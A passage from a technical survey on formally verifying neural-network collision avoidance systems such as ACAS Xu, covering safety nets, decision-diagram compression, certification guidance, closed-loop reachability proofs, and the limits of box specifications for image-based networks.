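5. Store every box that fails, together with the part of the table that covers it. This store is the "safety net".
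6. In flight, check whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

If the table gives COC at some corners of a box and weak left at the others, the network may give either advisory anywhere inside. The box fails if the network could advise a strong right turn at any point in it. This rule avoids the problem that VerticalCAS had, because it lets the network switch advisories anywhere within a grid cell. The table allows only one advisory in 87% of the boxes.

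The researchers tried this on a slice of the input space, with τ fixed at 0, the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. They divided the remaining inputs, distance and the two angles, into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. DeepPoly, a fast tool that only computes bounds, checked the boxes first, in about 15 minutes. The slower solvers Reluplex and Planet then spent 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network, on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided.

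Each stored box takes 24 bytes, for two corners with three coordinates each. The safety net for the public networks took up 974 kB, so roughly 40,000 boxes, or about 13%, must have failed. Some of these failures may reflect a change in the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that networks the team trained for the purpose needed safety nets of at most 162 kB.

Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying that these represent the worst case most of the time, which is weaker than the guarantee the design is meant to provide. Letting both speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. At the same rate, the slower solvers would need eight to ten months, although many machines could share the work.

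In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center published a simpler version in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They dropped the solver, ran the network on every grid point, and stored each point where its output differed from the table's. They tested this on two small open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
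| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point no matter how inaccurate the network is, but a less accurate network needs a longer list of exceptions. For VerticalCAS, that list uses more than 99% of the memory, though the researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

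The sweep checks the network only at grid points, so the design rounds each state to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network, as in the input-quantization method. This does not prove that the rounded state calls for the same advisory as the real one. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for each angle, or one every 9 degrees, so rounding can move the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that shifts its position sideways by nearly 1,600 feet, about three times the limit for a near mid-air collision. Damour and colleagues, by contrast, proved agreement throughout the boxes that passed. The German researchers leave extending their guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

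The other open question is whether the stored exceptions would take up too much memory in the full system. HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that the full operating range of ACAS Xu would require about 1.2 billion grid points for each combination of τ and previous advisory. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong, each combination would need about 4 million stored exceptions. Even in the compact format, with five inputs per entry, these would take up nearly 90 MB per combination, while the target for the whole system was 120 MB.

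### Compressing the table without a network

In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues showed that the table's advisories fit into a few megabytes without approximation. They used a **binary decision diagram**, a structure that finds an answer by checking the input one bit at a time. Where two sequences of checks continue in the same way, the diagram stores the shared part only once.

The order in which a diagram tests its variables matters. For example, suppose a function is true if x and y are both true, or if y and z are both true. A diagram that tests y first can stop immediately if y is false, whereas one that tests x and z first has to test y separately on several branches.

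For ACAS Xu, the team numbered the grid values of each variable and wrote the numbers in a binary Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit. Each state takes 30 bits. Neighboring states usually have the same advisory, so the code makes them easier to merge in the diagram. An algorithm then searched for a good order of questions. For the table with a previous strong right turn, reordering cut the diagram from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000.

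Each of the five tables covers about 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. The corresponding diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total. The team checked the diagrams' output against every table entry. On a desktop computer, finding an advisory took an average of 0.45 microseconds with a diagram, 1.6 with a network and 123 with the table.

The diagrams also make verification easier. To check a property, a program builds one diagram for the states in the domain and another for the states with a forbidden advisory, then tests whether the two share any states. The domain doesn't have to be a box. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, which requires COC when the intruder is directly behind the ownship, flying in nearly the same direction and no faster (v_int ≤ v_own). The speed condition is a relation between two inputs that no single box can express. The property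 holds on all five tables.

The compression preserves the advisories exactly but leaves out the scores. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for all of them, so the diagrams only work for one intruder at a time. The missing scores should cause trouble even with a single intruder, because the system handles sensor error by adding up weighted scores over several possible states. Storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Neither the diagrams nor the table show whether rounding to a grid point is harmless.

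For now, the one real advantage of networks is that they supply approximate scores using little memory. The case for using them to store single-intruder advisories is now weak.

### What aviation guidance asks for

A regulator needs to know where evidence applies. Aviation guidance describes this in terms of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a standard, AS6983. Under the draft process that Cofer outlines, developers derive the domain from the system's requirements, then show that the training and test data are complete and representative of it.

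They must also rule out unintended behaviour between the training points (generalisation), under small changes around those points (stability), and near the edge of the domain (robustness). Cofer expects the first approvals for critical functions to go to networks with a "simple" domain, which he describes as a small number of well-defined sensor values, each with a minimum and a maximum. Such a domain is an input box, and Pagetti (2023), in *ANITI DAYS 2023*, likewise gives the operational design domain of ACAS Xu as a set of predefined input ranges.

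Some earlier work on ACAS Xu uses a broader definition that also includes the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* treats the two kinds of definition as equivalent for its purposes. But a box over five sensor values cannot express a pilot's delay, or the assumption in the same work that every intruder broadcasts its position. A complete safety argument has to cover such conditions separately.

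Ten properties on small boxes are weak evidence about the whole domain. Damour and colleagues consider them insufficient for certification and point out that they have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard. They instead propose requiring agreement with the standardised table, and they embed this requirement in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Their case has 120 elements, including simulations that compare the hybrid system with the real table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops patterns for such arguments but warns that they may have to change, because the standard was still a draft.

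In its concept paper, EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on its training data. Such statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful. The German researchers argue that their sweep meets the objective with an error of exactly zero because it covers every grid point in the domain. Their argument holds only if the regulator accepts a list of grid points as the domain and treats the rounding as a separate question.

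The same study gives a maximum speed of 600 knots in the ACAS Xu standard, or about 1,013 feet per second. φ1 and φ2 require an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, so both boxes, and therefore every φ2 counterexample, lie entirely outside the standard's domain. Katz and colleagues could not have cited this limit because the standard came later. The standard also covers distances that the public networks do not, since it requires the system to track head-on traffic out to 14 nautical miles and their input range ends at ten.

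## Does proving properties on boxes show that the aircraft stay apart?

Proving the properties does not show that the aircraft stay apart. All ten published properties could hold and the aircraft could still collide, because each property concerns a single advisory and an encounter may involve more than a hundred. For example, φ4 fixes the relative heading ψ at 0 and forbids clear of conflict (COC) when the ownship is catching up with a slower intruder. If the network advises a strong left turn, one second later ψ is −3 degrees, which is outside the box, so φ4 no longer restricts the network. It could then advise a strong right turn, then another strong left, and so on. At the slowest closure in the box, this weaving would move the ownship only about 240 feet sideways before the aircraft meet, whereas a steady strong turn would leave 1,070 feet between them.

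Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore call the published properties sanity checks. A sensible network should pass them, but passing doesn't guarantee safety over time. Guaranteeing that requires proving a closed-loop property, which is that no near mid-air collision ever occurs from any allowed start if the ownship follows the system's advisories. A program that proves this has to combine the networks with the equations of motion of both aircraft.

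### Dropping inputs that cannot matter

The equations of motion also justify ignoring some inputs, because a bad advisory does no harm in a state that no encounter can reach. Let R be the set of states that an encounter can reach from an allowed start, and let P be the set of states from which the system's advisories lead to a near mid-air collision. The system is safe exactly when R and P have no state in common.

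φ5 is a good example, because every input in its box is already a near mid-air collision. A proof that no encounter ends in a near mid-air collision would also prove that no encounter reaches this box, and the advisory there would then make no difference.

This filter is stricter than asking whether an encounter looks plausible, but R depends on the networks and on what the intruder may do. Retraining the networks can bring excluded inputs back, and an intruder that turns can reach states that one flying straight cannot.

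### Following encounters forward

Julian and Kochenderfer computed an approximation of R for HorizontalCAS, the small open-source system modelled on ACAS Xu. Their version fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second (118 knots) and the intruder's at 185 (110 knots). That leaves three inputs for each of the 40 networks: the intruder's position in Cartesian coordinates and its relative heading. The method works as follows:

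1. Divide the input range into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell and each network, use the solver ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell.
3. Mark all cells as reachable at τ = 80 seconds, the largest value.
4. For each marked cell and each of its possible advisories, compute a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. Mark every cell that this box overlaps.
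5. Add the cells at the edge of the sensor range, since a distant intruder may come closer in altitude at any time.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the marked cells include a near mid-air collision or stop changing.

If the set of marked cells stops changing and includes no collision, the system is safe for all future time. If it does include a collision, that collision may be one that no real encounter could reach, because the method marks a whole cell even when only part of it is reachable. Suppose the cells are 200 feet long and an oncoming intruder is 10,000 to 10,200 feet ahead. If neither aircraft turns, the gap shrinks by 385 feet in one second, to between 9,615 and 9,815 feet. This range overlaps the cells from 9,600 to 9,800 and from 9,800 to 10,000 feet, so the method marks both, and the 200-foot range becomes a 400-foot one.

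HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells. Checking five advisories in each of 40 networks for every cell took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds per query. No collision cell was reachable at τ = 0. The set of cells marked reachable stopped changing 115 seconds later, and the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* criticises the method for checking separation only at discrete instants. The margin in this result is large enough to cover the time between checks. The aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, and no moment is more than half a second from a check, so they can be at most 193 feet closer than the checks show. That still leaves more than 850 feet between them.

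A bigger limitation is that the proof assumes the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. Allowing the turn rates to vary even slightly made a collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerts. The new networks alert more often, but they passed with a turn-rate tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft.

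Two other attempts failed:

- **Equal speeds.** When the intruder flew as fast as the ownship, the approximation let it creep closer than it really could, until it reached a collision cell. If the intruder is at least as fast and agile as the ownship and may manoeuvre freely, no method can prove safety, because the intruder can chase the ownship down.
- **Position error of 5%.** The researchers enlarged each cell by 5% of its distance from the ownship, or 1,000 feet at a distance of 20,000. ReluVal then took about a hundred times as long. Many of the enlarged cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn after any previous advisory, so the ownship could keep reversing until the intruder arrived.

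Neither failure shows that the networks would cause a collision, only that this method could not rule one out.

The same computation shows how long the system can ignore an intruder, for instance while it avoids another one. Julian and Kochenderfer used a starting set with no intruders inside a circle around the ownship. A collision was still reachable when the circle had a radius of 6,000 feet and its centre was 4,000 feet ahead of the ownship. With the radius increased to 6,800 feet and the centre moved to 4,800 feet ahead, the method proved safety. As long as the intruder is outside this larger circle, the system can start to respond in time, so its earlier advisories don't matter. They suggest using coarser cells in such regions to save computation.

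VerticalCAS was easier to analyse, needing 653,600 cells and 5.5 CPU-hours with the intruder in level flight. The proof still held when the ownship's acceleration could differ from the advised value by 5 feet per second squared, though the smallest separation was then 101 feet, one foot above the limit. The proof failed with a pilot delay of three seconds. If the pilot is still following an earlier order to climb when the system orders a descent, the ownship may pass above the intruder, and the system then reverses its advisory again. A rule against a second reversal restored the proof.

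*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* applies a forward method to the ACAS Xu networks themselves, with both aircraft at the same altitude. The method follows only reachable states instead of querying every cell in advance, and it bounds the aircraft's positions at every instant. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second (415 knots), the intruder at 600 (355 knots), and the encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet. The researchers divided the possible starting states into 198,764 pieces and split the difficult ones further. After 12 days, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states.

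For intruders approaching from the front left or front right, the share was only about 75%, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. The unproved regions may include real collisions, or the bounds may have been too loose. The late start also makes the task harder than it would be in service, since the networks accept intruders out to 60,760 feet. The incomplete map is still useful because the aircraft could switch to a more cautious controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved region.

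### Working backward from collisions

Bak and Tran computed P instead, again for the original ACAS Xu networks. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and at once. COC means that the ownship flies straight. An encounter must start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. The search has four steps:

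1. Take all states with a horizontal separation under 500 feet and τ = 0, and divide them into pieces. The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With five possible last advisories, and either level flight or converging altitudes, this gave 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate this calculation is linear and adds no approximation error.
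3. Round the earlier states to the grid and run the networks on the rounded values. Keep only the states in which a network really gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the piece is harmless. If the search gets back to a distance above 60,760 feet, it has found a path from an allowed start to a collision.

The result applies to a modified system, in which the networks always receive rounded inputs. When the search finds a collision in this system, the program replays the encounter from the same starting state without rounding. If the replay ends safely, the program makes the rounding grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one.

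Finding collisions in the original networks usually took less than a minute. Bak and Tran published four encounters in full, and the table shows how each ends. The straight-flight figures are calculated from the published starting states with the closest-approach formulas. For the fast ownship, the last two columns give the horizontal distance when vertical separation is lost. For the level encounters, they give the closest approach on straight courses and the distance at the last published step.

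| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | If neither turns | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late warning, level | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | 490 ft | 309 ft |
| Intruder from behind, level | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | 4,260 ft | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship, τ = 75 s at the start | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | 56,000 ft | 498.5 ft |
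| Slow intruder, level | 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | 75 ft | 471 ft |

In the first encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help.

In the second, the system causes the collision. The intruder would have passed about 4,260 feet away, but while the intruder is still nine nautical miles behind, the system starts a right turn of almost 90 degrees that takes the ownship into the intruder's path.

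The third encounter looks even worse on this measure. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed each other while still vertically separated and been nine nautical miles apart by τ = 0. With the system, the ownship turns right for 70 seconds and ends up 1.5 feet inside the limit.

The fourth collision is probably linked to the jump in the bearing θ between −π and π. The ownship has been turning left for 86 seconds when the intruder passes directly behind it. The bearing goes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees, although the actual direction changes by only 1.3 degrees. In the same second, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. The ownship turns back and comes within 500 feet of the intruder 16 seconds later.

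None of the inputs in these four encounters lies in any of the ten published boxes, so a set of networks could satisfy all ten properties and still produce all of these collisions.

### The speeds for which a proof exists

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a fast ownship. They proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using a grid twice as fine in position and speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the rounded system failed, and further refinement led to the collision at 964.1 feet per second in the original networks.

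The proof covers speeds from 592 to 711 knots. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and Ikhana's listed airspeed is 171 knots. The proof overlaps with the speeds in the ACAS Xu standard only from about 592 to 600 knots (1,000 to 1,013 feet per second).

Even in this range, the proof does not cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. The checks would probably catch a nearly identical encounter that started slightly earlier or later, but the proof does not establish this.

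Bak and Tran also ran their method at the speeds from the HorizontalCAS proof, 200 and 185 feet per second. They proved the ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs safe in 60.6 seconds, although these networks are larger than the HorizontalCAS ones. If all 128 processors were busy, that is about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for the forward method. But the forward method covers networks with unrounded inputs and can include sensor error and pilot delay, although the proofs sometimes fail when these are included.

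### How much random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran compared their search with simulation by running 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in level flight and another 100 batches with converging altitudes. They sampled the encounters evenly across the operating range.

| | Level flight | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
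| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

That is one collision in about 88,000 level encounters and one in about 21 million with converging altitudes. Collisions are rarer in the second kind of encounter because the aircraft must also be close together at the moment they lose vertical separation.

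In the level collisions, the ownship flew at an average of 133 feet per second (79 knots) and the intruder at 998 (591 knots). One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft, but the averages are clear. No intruder in these simulated collisions flew slower than 927.6 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1.

So simulation shows that the system can fail, but is misleading about where. An engineer who saw only the simulated collisions might conclude that an ownship flying at 500 feet per second was safe. A low overall rate can also hide collisions like the second one in the earlier table. Designers often judge an avoidance system by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without it. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

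### Test cases for closed-loop tools

Other researchers have proved safety for much smaller sets of encounters. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed ten collision-course encounters, all in level flight. Each encounter has fixed speeds and headings, and the ownship starts anywhere within 5,000 feet of a given point in one direction and 200 feet in the other. The system issues an advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

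Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved that the ownship stays safe in all ten encounters. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours. The researchers say the ten cases are not meant to cover the whole state space, so the proofs don't contradict the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

The experiment also showed that small differences can change a whole encounter. When the researchers ran the same random starts in both tools, eight of the ten encounters gave almost identical flight paths. In the other two, a head-on approach and an approach from directly behind, the paths sometimes differed by hundreds of feet, and in one run by about 1,100. The researchers suspect small differences in how the tools compute the motion. In both encounters, turning left and turning right are almost equally good, so a tiny numerical difference may change the advisory. A proof about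 one implementation may therefore not describe the flight path in another.

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The first, T1, varies only the intruder's starting position. The last, T8, varies the intruder's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Sheikhi and Bak considered T8 too difficult for the verification tools of the time. They think rounding the inputs scales better but may not work for controllers with more inputs.

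They also ran a million simulations of each benchmark. In T8, about 8 in a million level encounters ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight. When it held a constant turn, between 411 and 599 in a million did, depending on the turn, even though the intruder was not trying to hit the ownship. (The paper labels its rates both as percentages and as collisions per million, but only the percentages fit Bak and Tran's results.) Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight, which excludes the turning encounters, where collisions were at least 50 times as common.

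Neither of the yearly competitions has covered the full problem. The neural network competition still tests ACAS Xu on the ten open-loop properties, as Ladner and colleagues describe. The other, ARCH-COMP, covers closed-loop systems, but its benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance is VerticalCAS. In the setup described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), the ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends towards it at one of four rates, 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The ownship must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds.

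With two ways to choose the pilot's acceleration, there are eight instances. The tool CORA proved three and found violations in the other five, taking under 0.2 seconds for each instance. These violations are not collisions, because the test ends 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. No network could pass four of those five instances from every allowed start. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up at a third of g, the strongest acceleration in the model, it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. At the fastest descent rate, 28.5 feet per second, it gets even closer.

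Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 ARCH-COMP results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis, because a proof from either direction is enough but each direction has weaknesses. *Closing the Loop* (2026) divides difficult problems into smaller ones and tests this approach on nine ARCH-COMP benchmarks.

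### Properties that guarantee separation

*Vancomycert* points out that when tools push sets of states forward in time, their approximation errors build up from step to step, so they can usually prove safety only for a limited period. The HorizontalCAS proof avoided this limit because its set of marked cells stopped changing.

Another way around the limit is to return to properties of a single advisory but derive them from the motion of the aircraft. Suppose S is a set of states that contains every allowed start and no collision. The system is safe forever if

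for every state s in S, the advisory in s leads to another state in S.

This is an open-loop property, because a solver can check it one advisory at a time. Unlike φ1 to φ10, it implies that the aircraft stay apart, and the equations of motion determine its domain. The safeable regions for VerticalCAS are based on the same idea.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) turns this into a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a set of rules stating which actions are allowed in which situations. A theorem prover first establishes that any controller obeying the rules is safe for unlimited time. The method then translates the rules into a specification for the network, and a solver checks whether the network satisfies it. Because the theorem prover handles the motion and leaves only the network to the solver, neither has to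 simulate an encounter step by step.

The method proved that the vertical collision avoidance networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, taking 0.35 and 0.28 hours respectively. It also found unsafe advisories in other networks. In one case, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network changes the advisory to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, which can lead to a near mid-air collision.

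## Why does the method fail for images, and what replaces it?

A network that reads handwritten digits from greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A box over these inputs has the same mathematical form as φ3, and a solver can work on it, but none of the four conditions that give the ACAS Xu boxes their meaning holds for these images.

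A pixel's brightness is a physical quantity, but a bound on one pixel does not describe the scene. An engineer who reads that pixel 14 in row 9 lies between 0.2 and 0.4 cannot tell which digit the image shows, or whether it shows one at all, and so has no grounds for disputing the bound.

Pixels also depend on one another. For instance, the digits in the usual test collection have a dark margin, and the outermost ring of each image contains 108 pixels. If every pixel takes an independent random value between 0 and 1, the chance that all 108 are darker than 0.1 is one in 10¹⁰⁸, so almost every image in the full pixel box is random noise. A tighter box could keep the margin dark, but it could not make the inner pixels form a digit. Most inner pixels are white in some digits and black in others, so a box that contains all the digits must allow both values at each of these pixels, in every combination.

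Nobody has a formula for the valid images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. (Sydney Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz of Reluplex.) They point out that stating the domain in pixels would require them to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

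The right output is just as hard to state, because people label individual images, not regions of the input space. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) avoids labels by comparing the network's own scores. One property in its appendix concerns a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Whenever "sneaker" has the highest score, that score must be closer to the score for "sandal" than to the score for "shirt". This is sensible for pictures of shoes, but the property covers the full pixel box, so a counterexample can be static that the network classifies as a sneaker.

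Ten values per input give 100,000 cells for the five ACAS Xu inputs, but 10⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 784 pixels. Shrinking the image does not help enough. The taxiing network receives only 8 by 16 pixels, which still gives 10¹²⁸ cells.

### A small box around one image

For images, researchers usually check local robustness instead, which the Reluplex team also tested on ACAS Xu. The domain is a box around a single labelled image, in which each pixel may change by at most a small radius ε. The network's outputs in the box are compared with a human label, rather than with the network's own answer at the centre as in the ACAS Xu test. The label is correct for the whole box if ε is too small for any allowed change to turn one digit into another.

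The method fails because of which images such a box contains. For example, suppose a row of eight pixels crosses the edge between a black area and a white one, and ε is 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in a common image file.

| Row | Pixel values | Largest change | In the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| Faint noise | 0.02, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 1, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.02 | yes |
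| Edge half a pixel further right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | no |
| Edge one pixel further right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | no |
| Plain grey | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | no |

A viewer would hardly notice the noise or a one-pixel shift, and neither changes what the picture shows. But the noise stays inside the box, while the shift is fifty times the radius. Enlarging the box to include shifts also adds rows that show a different picture. The box includes the half-pixel shift only once ε reaches 0.5, and it then also includes plain grey, which has no edge. To include the full shift, ε must be 1, and the box then contains every possible row.

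Shifts of this size are common. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, turning it by about 0.03 degrees moves every edge near the middle of the picture by roughly one pixel. When ε is 0.02, the box covers a fiftieth of that shift.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes natural images as a thin curved surface in the space of all pixel values. A small box around one image extends in every direction, mostly away from the surface. A change of viewpoint moves the image along the surface and soon out of the box. A box large enough to contain the new views also contains so many other points that the solver's bounds become too loose to prove anything.

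### What the small box does model

The small box is a good model of some real disturbances. Electronic noise in a camera sensor changes each pixel slightly and almost independently of its neighbors, so a product of small intervals describes it well. The box also suits an attacker who can alter the image file and wants the change to go unnoticed. Such an attacker does not need a picture that a camera could have taken, so a counterexample still matters even if it is unnatural.

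Even for these two purposes, each pixel's change has to stay within the bound ε. A dead pixel can change by the full range from 0 to 1, and so can the pixels under a sticker that an attacker puts on a traffic sign. Either change puts the input outside the box, even though it affects only part of the image.

An input box around an image also leaves out changes to the scene or the view. An earlier study searched for sequences of noise that would make the taxiing network steer off the runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues argue that such noise doesn't cover skid marks on the tarmac or changes in lighting, which an aircraft is much more likely to meet.

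The boxes around separate images also leave gaps between them, unlike the regions around the ACAS Xu grid points, which join up. Two photographs of the same digit usually differ by far more than 0.02 in some pixel, so their boxes do not touch, and a proof for each box does not cover the images in between.

### Moving the box back to physical variables

The edge example also suggests a remedy. Let s be the distance in pixels by which the edge moves to the right, from 0 to 1. The row is then

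(0, 0, 0, 0, 1 − s, 1, 1, 1).

A programmer can add this formula to the network as a new first layer with the single input s. The domain is then the interval from 0 to 1, which includes the half-pixel and full-pixel shifts and excludes plain grey. For brightness, the new layer instead takes one input b and adds it to every pixel.

In general, a procedure R turns a few variables s into an image, and the property reads

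for every s in B, f(R(s)) satisfies C.

B is again a box, and people can name most of the quantities it bounds. But the solver's proof is now about the images that R produces, so it applies to a real camera only if R is right. Researchers have built R in several ways, each relying on a different assumption.

| How R makes an image | Variables in the box | What a proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
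| Warps one photograph by a formula | camera angle or position | the surface in view is flat, if the camera changes position |
| Runs a trained image generator | sideways position, heading and two unnamed numbers | the generator can produce every image the camera might take |
| Applies the geometry of a camera | where the runway's edge lines appear in the image | the camera sees the edge lines and nothing else |
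| Renders a reconstructed 3D scene | camera position and angles | the reconstruction matches the real scene |

### Warping one photograph

Earlier methods put an interval on the angle by which a picture rotates in its own plane. Durand and colleagues extend this to a camera that moves in three dimensions. They use a **homography**, the formula that relates two views of the same flat surface. Its variables for the change of view are three angles and three displacements.

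Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle κ. The pixel in the middle of the new image then shows a point that was

L · tan κ

pixels from the middle of the old one, where L is the focal length measured in pixels. With L = 100, a turn of 1 degree gives 1.7 pixels and a turn of 5 degrees gives 8.7. As κ grows, the pixel sweeps across the old picture, and its brightness rises and falls along an irregular curve. A solver needs straight lines, so the method proceeds as follows:

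1. Compute the pixel's brightness at a number of angles, and fit straight lines close above and below these values.
2. Use a limit on how steeply the brightness can change (a Lipschitz constant) to calculate how far the curve could stray past the lines between the sampled angles.
3. Move the lines outwards by that amount, so that the whole curve lies between them.
4. Do the same for every pixel, and give all the lines to a solver with κ as their common input.

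Durand and colleagues applied this to networks from the yearly verification competition, using 100 images from each of three collections. The table gives the percentage of images for which the solver proved that the network's correct answer never changes.

| Change of view | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5 degrees | 61 | 69 | 0 |
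| Pitch, 0 to 5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5 degrees | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward movement, 0 to 1 metre | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways movement, 0 to 1 metre | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical movement, 0 to 1 metre | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Networks pass on fewer images as the allowed movement grows. For the digits, the share falls from 76% for a yaw of up to 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10. The team also tested a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. This network had not been trained to be robust, and it passed on only 16% of the images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres and on 1% when the camera could turn by 1 degree.

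An image can fail this test even if the network would get it right. Each pixel can still vary a little between its two lines, independently of the others, so the solver also considers some images that no camera angle would give. For the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 queries timed out.

If the camera only turns, the formula holds for any scene. If it changes position, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and may hide them, so the formula is exact only for a flat surface such as a sign or a runway. The method also needs the focal length L, which the test images don't include, so the researchers chose values that gave reasonable and comparable angles. The degrees in the table therefore depend partly on that choice.

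A turning camera also brings new parts of the scene into view, so the method has to fill in the missing pixels with made-up values. For small photographs and a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, filling the gap with black gave proofs for 34% of the images, and filling it with a mirror image of the picture gave proofs for 42%. Each proof still covers only one photograph and the views close to it.

### A learned model of the runway

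Katz, Corso and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every position on the runway, so they replaced the camera with a trained image generator. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls this approach the state of the art, since no established method describes the range of images a real camera might produce.

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Its controller estimates two quantities from each image, the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, and sets the steering angle to

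−0.74p − 0.44θ.

The team collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with p between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30 and 30 degrees, and used them to train a **generative adversarial network** (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the other network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the generator takes p, θ and two further numbers, z₁ and z₂, and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

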